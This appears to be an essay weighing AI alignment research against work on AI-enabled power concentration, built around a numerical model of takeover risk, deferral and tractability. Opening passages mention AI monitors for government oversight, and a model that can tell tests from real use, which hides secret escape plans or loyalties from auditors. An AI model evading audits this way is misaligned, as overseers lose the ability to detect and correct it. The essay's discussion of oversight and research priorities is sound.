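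The essay's alternative is to give AI to the people who oversee the government. The limited context and strict obedience that make a model a poor judge of politics could make it a good monitor. An oversight body could show an AI monitor secret files and then erase the monitor's memory, which is impossible with a human inspector. Officials also could not hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. But the monitor itself would have to be trustworthy, so this structural remedy depends on alignment. Legislators would also have to give it access to the files and decide what it may report.

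Better tests would also reduce both risks. If Astra can recognise a test about half the time, it is harder for auditors to find either a secret plan to escape or a secret loyalty to a general. A way to stop models from telling tests apart from real use would help auditors find both.

### When the two compete for people and money

Alignment and structural research compete most directly for grants from philanthropists, who can usually fund either. AI companies can't shift money between the two as easily. Anthropic can pay its employees to work on alignment, but it would be an odd funder of a campaign to limit its own power, and the campaign would struggle to look independent. Structural researchers outside the companies may therefore take no money from the company budgets that pay for most alignment work.

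Many specialists also have little choice between the two, because their skills suit only one. An engineer who trains models well may know little about how courts restrain presidents, and a constitutional lawyer is unlikely to improve a training method. If the engineer would make five times as much progress on alignment as on structural risk, switching to structural research makes sense only if the same amount of progress there is more than five times as valuable. The choice is more open for students, who have not specialised yet, and for people like Casper, who can do both. Good managers and people who can explain AI to governments are scarce in both fields. Officials' attention is also scarce, since a minister who agrees to one meeting about AI may not agree to a second.

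On projects that need both technical and policy staff, hiring one group can make the other more productive. For example, engineers can work out how to detect secret training in a data centre, but without lawyers and diplomats they may never get permission to go inside. Diplomats, in turn, cannot promise inspections that nobody knows how to carry out. A funder who pays for only one group may therefore get very little from it.

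## A worked comparison of one more researcher on each side

A funder who can pay for one more researcher in either field has to combine several uncertain judgements: how likely takeover is, how people would fare if there is no takeover, how much work later AI will do, and how crowded each field already is. The small model below combines these using illustrative inputs, and is mainly useful for showing which inputs can reverse the choice.

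Let *a* be the probability that people avoid a takeover by misaligned AI. Let *s* be the probability that, if they avoid it, they keep control of their future instead of losing it to a small group or to automated institutions. A good outcome requires both, so its probability is *a* × *s*.

Suppose one more alignment researcher would raise *a* by a small amount, Δ*a*, and one more structural researcher would raise *s* by Δ*s*. The alignment researcher adds *s* × Δ*a* to the probability of a good outcome, and the structural researcher adds *a* × Δ*s*. Structural work is better when Δ*s*/Δ*a* is greater than *s*/*a*. *Formalizing extinction risk reduction vs longtermism*, a short forum post, derives the same rule for choosing between preventing extinction and improving the future that follows survival.

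### Two cases

In the hard-alignment case, people have a 50 percent chance of avoiding takeover and, if they avoid it, a 90 percent chance of keeping control. In the weak-institutions case, they have a 93 percent chance of avoiding takeover, about what Greenblatt thinks a determined effort could achieve, but then only a 60 percent chance of keeping control.

| | Hard alignment | Weak institutions |
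|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding takeover (*a*) | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Chance of then keeping control (*s*) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a good outcome (*a* × *s*) | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Threshold for structural work (*s*/*a*) | 1.8 | 0.65 |

A threshold of 1.8 means the structural researcher must add more than 1.8 percentage points to *s* for every point the alignment researcher would add to *a* in order to do more good. Structural work is at a disadvantage here because it helps only if takeover is avoided, which happens in half of futures. In the weak-institutions case, alignment work is at a disadvantage because 40 percent of the futures it saves from takeover go wrong anyway.

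*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies the same reasoning to separate causes of extinction. If AI has a 90 percent chance of ending the world and pandemics have a 10 percent chance, removing one percentage point of AI risk does as much good as removing nine percentage points of pandemic risk. Reducing the larger risk does more good because surviving a pandemic is worth little if AI will probably kill everyone.

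Still, a handicap of 1.8 is small for a world in which takeover is as likely as not. Other inputs can easily outweigh it.

### Leaving work to later AI

The most important of these is deferral. Let *d* be the share of a structural researcher's contribution that later AI would make anyway, in time to be useful. Only the remaining 1 − *d* counts, so the threshold becomes *s*/*a* divided by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.8, the threshold rises from 1.8 to 9 in the hard-alignment case and from 0.65 to about 3.2 in the weak-institutions case.

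Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) considers discounting the value of such work by 90 percent and argues that the remaining value can often still be very high. That discount would double the thresholds again, to 18 and about 6.5.

A single value of *d* hides large differences between projects. In the hard-alignment case, *d* might be 0.95 for the design of a tax system, and the threshold would be 36. For a ban on hidden loyalties in military AI, *d* might be 0.2, and the threshold would be only 2.25.

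People who discount structural work this way often forget to discount alignment work too. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* points out that leading AI companies plan to delegate much of their alignment research to AI, arguably including the hardest parts. If later AI would do half of an alignment researcher's work anyway, the thresholds fall from 9 to 4.5 and from 3.2 to 1.6. The discount cancels out if it is the same for both fields.

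### What one person adds to a crowded field

Nobody has measured Δ*a* or Δ*s*. People commonly start by assuming that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, justified this for problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. If a problem might need 10, 100 or 1,000 years of work, and nobody knows which, going from 10 to 20 years has about the same chance of solving it as going from 100 to 200.

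Whole fields often behave similarly, because researchers tend to take the easiest opportunities first. In an example from Cotton-Barratt, spending on medical research grows by 3 percent a year and people gain six months of healthy life each decade. Every 3 percent increase in total spending then adds about 0.6 months of healthy life, however large the total has become.

With logarithmic returns, the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the total effort, as Dickens assumed. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 100 on structural risk, and doubling either workforce would add five percentage points to *a* or *s*. One more person would then raise *a* by about 0.0072 points or *s* by about 0.072 points, so Δ*s*/Δ*a* is 10. In the hard-alignment case with *d* at 0.8, this ratio is just above the threshold of 9, so the structural researcher would add slightly more to the chance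 of a good outcome (0.0072 points) than the alignment researcher (0.0065 points).

Small changes in the inputs reverse this result. Each number in the table is what the structural researcher achieves divided by what the alignment researcher achieves, so a number below 1 favours alignment.

| Assumption | Hard alignment | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.8, ten times as many people in alignment | 1.1 | 3.1 |
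| *d* = 0.7 instead | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| *d* = 0.85 instead | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Doubling structural work achieves 20 percent less | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Doubling structural work achieves two-thirds less | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Only five times as many people in alignment | 0.6 | 1.6 |

In the hard-alignment case, the two researchers are equally valuable when *d* is 0.82 or when structural work is 10 percent less tractable. Nobody can estimate either quantity that precisely. In the weak-institutions case, most of these changes don't alter the result, and the alignment researcher is more valuable only if *d* exceeds 0.93.

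A funder could easily count the same discount twice. According to Cotton-Barratt, the total effort that matters is all the work, past and future, done before people need the solution. Suppose humans will do 100 years of structural research and AI will do the equivalent of another 400 in time. The total is 500, so one more year is worth a fifth of what it would be if humans did all the work, which is the same discount as a *d* of 0.8. The funder can include AI's work in the total or apply *d*, but doing both would divide the value by 25 rather than 5.

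The logarithmic assumption may also fail for fields as young as structural AI risk. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic at the very start of a field. Cotton-Barratt also mentions research in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in young fields, and logarithmically only in mature ones. If the same square-root curve described both alignment and structural work, a tenfold difference in staff would make Δ*s* only about 3.2 times Δ*a*. Alignment would then be clearly the better choice in the hard-alignment case, and the two would be nearly tied in the weak-institutions case.

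### Structural work that also prevents takeover

The comparison so far assumes that each researcher affects only one factor. But an agreement that slows the race between AI companies would raise both *a* and *s*. Later AI cannot do the work on such an agreement, because that work has to happen before the danger of takeover has passed, so *d* doesn't apply to it.

If a structural researcher raises *a* by a quarter as much as an alignment researcher would, the thresholds with *d* at 0.8 fall by a quarter, from 9 to 6.75 and from 3.2 to 2.4. If the structural researcher raises *a* just as much, the threshold is zero, and any improvement in *s* is an extra gain. Some work on verifying treaties or securing AI companies against theft might raise *a* by nearly as much as alignment research, but a study of how to share income after automation would not.

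Alignment research can have harmful side effects, as Dai and Casper fear. Suppose each point it adds to *a* permanently takes half a point off *s*. The threshold then falls from 9 to 6.5 in the hard-alignment case and from 3.2 to 0.7 in the weak-institutions case, where alignment research loses more than three-quarters of its value. However, this is a large effect to assume, and neither Dai nor Casper has estimated its size.

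### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual way to combine importance, tractability and neglectedness is to multiply them, which requires the exact definitions that *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* sets out. For researchers, they are:

- importance, the good done per percent of the problem solved
- tractability, the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources
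- neglectedness, the percent increase in resources from one more researcher

The intermediate units cancel, leaving the good done by one more researcher, which the two-factor model also estimates. In that model, a problem's importance is the gain from solving it completely. In the hard-alignment case, raising *a* to 1 would add 45 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome and raising *s* to 1 would add 5, so alignment is nine times as important. In the weak-institutions case, structural risk is about nine times as important, with a possible gain of 37 points compared with 4 for alignment.

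The ratio of nine is larger than the original threshold of 1.8 because the formula measures progress as a share of the remaining problem instead of in percentage points. In the hard-alignment case, solving 1 percent of the alignment problem adds half a point to *a*, while solving 1 percent of the structural problem adds a tenth of a point to *s*.

"Equally tractable" can therefore mean two different things, and the choice between them affects the result more than most of the inputs do. The structural researcher's narrow win in the hard-alignment case assumed that doubling either workforce would add five percentage points. If doubling would instead solve a tenth of what remains of either problem, Δ*s* is twice Δ*a*, and the alignment researcher achieves 4.5 times as much. In the weak-institutions case, the same change increases the structural researcher's advantage from about 3 times to almost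 18 times. The five-point assumption favors structural work in the hard-alignment case, where *s* is already 0.9. Five more points would remove half of the remaining risk, which is a lot to expect from doubling a small field.

Forethought's paper uses a model with the same structure, but its second factor is broader than *s*. It measures how good the future will be if people survive, as a share of the best they could feasibly achieve. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future would be 10 percent as good as it could be, raising the second factor by one percentage point does 8 times as much good as raising the chance of survival by one point. Closing 1 percent of the remaining gap in the second factor does 36 times as much good as closing 1 percent of the gap in survival. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Introducing Better Futures* that raising the quality of the future from 10 to 12.5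 percent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

These large ratios depend on a moral view as well as a forecast. MacAskill thinks a world most people would call a utopia might still be far worse than the best feasible one. Someone who thought such a world was 80 percent as good as the best, and expected it to come about if humanity survives, would find the two problems equally important.

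Forethought estimates that improving the future is about 100 times as important as ensuring survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, which would leave improving the future with about a 100-fold advantage. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two goals are at least comparable. This caution seems right, since Forethought calls tractability its least certain estimate.

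Tractability arguably can't vary enormously. If doubling the effort on a problem gives a 10 percent chance of solving it, then with logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same chance. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable. Most problems that people seriously consider lie between these extremes, which differ by a factor of about 100. The main exceptions are problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, which is how Soares describes the core of alignment and how Dickens describes gradual disempowerment. Even within the normal range, tractability could vary by far more than the 11 percent margin in the hard-alignment case.

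*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* shows how back-of-the-envelope calculations of this kind can go wrong. Suppose a funder decides that structural risk includes the fair division of other galaxies, which makes the problem 1,000 times more important. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, a structural researcher looks at least ten times more valuable for doing the same work. A similar error is to count every way people could lose control when estimating importance, but only the few specialists in AI-enabled power concentration when estimating neglectedness.

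### Multiplication or a strict bottleneck

In the two-factor model, progress on either factor always helps. If there were a strict bottleneck instead, the weaker factor alone would set the outcome. In the hard-alignment case, the outcome would be 0.5, and structural work would add nothing until *a* reached 0.9. In the weak-institutions case, it would be 0.6, and alignment work would add nothing until *s* reached 0.93. So even a strict bottleneck would justify putting alignment first only if alignment were the weaker factor.

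Two dangers that arrive one after the other could create a bottleneck of this kind if the same quality determined whether people survived both, but they do not normally do so. If we ranked 100 possible worlds by how competently people run them, the best 50 might avoid takeover, and the best 90 might be competent enough to keep control of obedient AI. All 50 worlds that avoid takeover would be among those 90, so better institutions would help only worlds that misaligned AI had already taken over.

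But in this example everyone who avoids takeover keeps control, so *s* is 1, not 0.9. Calling alignment a strict bottleneck therefore means claiming that almost no structural risk would remain once people had avoided takeover. Anyone who accepts that some would remain has to weigh the two kinds of work against each other.

### What the model leaves out

The model values rule by a small group no more highly than takeover. Suppose instead that rule by a small group is half as good as a future in which people keep control, while takeover is still worth nothing. Structural work is then worth less, and alignment work is worth more because some of the futures it saves are worth having even if a small group rules. With *d* at 0.8, the thresholds rise from 9 to 19 and from 3.2 to 8.6. If lasting rule by a small group is worse than takeover by the same amount, the thresholds fall to 5.7 and 1.4. People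 who agree on every probability could still choose differently because they disagree about how bad rule by a small group would be.

Returns may also come in jumps. A commenter on the tractability argument pointed out that raising spending on COVID-19 vaccines from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could supply billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. Similarly, a treaty may be worthless until it has enough inspectors to detect cheating. A neglected field can then be a bad place for one more person, unless others are likely to follow. *Concave and convex altruism* argues that uncertainty about where a jump will come restores diminishing returns on average, but a funder who knows that a project needs twenty people shouldn't pay for only one.

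The futures that alignment research saves may also be unusually bad. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future 19 percent as good as the best possible one, while the badly run world has a 38 percent risk and a future only 1 percent as good. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that they are in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9 percent of the best possible one on average, about a fifth of the 10 percent average across the two worlds. If *s* were 0.6 rather than 0.9 in the futures that alignment research saves, the threshold of 9 would fall to 6. Forethought concedes that the correlation between high risk and bad futures could run the other way.

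For an individual, personal fit can matter more than any of this. If a lawyer would achieve three times as much as a typical structural researcher, the field's typical Δ*s*/Δ*a* needs to be only 3 in the hard-alignment case, instead of 9.

Above all, Δ*a* and Δ*s* are guesses. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the inputs to a similar model, which compared safety work for AI that arrives soon with safety work for AI that arrives later. Their median answers made work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one. Combining the lowest answers to each question would make it about an eighth as valuable, and combining the highest would make it about 150 times as valuable. He noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

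*ITN 201* recommends changing several inputs together to match a particular worldview. The table does this for four combinations of views.

| View | *a* | *s* | *d* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard, but obedient AI would mostly fix the rest | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30 |
| Alignment is hard, and so is keeping control afterwards | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Alignment is easy, and obedient AI would mostly fix the rest | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 10 |
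| Alignment is easy, but keeping control afterwards is hard | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

If Δ*s* is ten times Δ*a*, structural work is clearly the better choice whenever keeping control is hard, even for someone who expects alignment to fail 70 percent of the time. Changing one's mind about how hard alignment is moves the threshold by a factor of two or three, while changing one's mind about whether obedient AI would solve the remaining problems moves it by a factor of 8 to 11. With these inputs, the dispute between Greenblatt and Kulveit about what people would do with loyal AI matters more to the choice than the dispute between Soares and Garriga-Alonso about whether people will get loyal AI.
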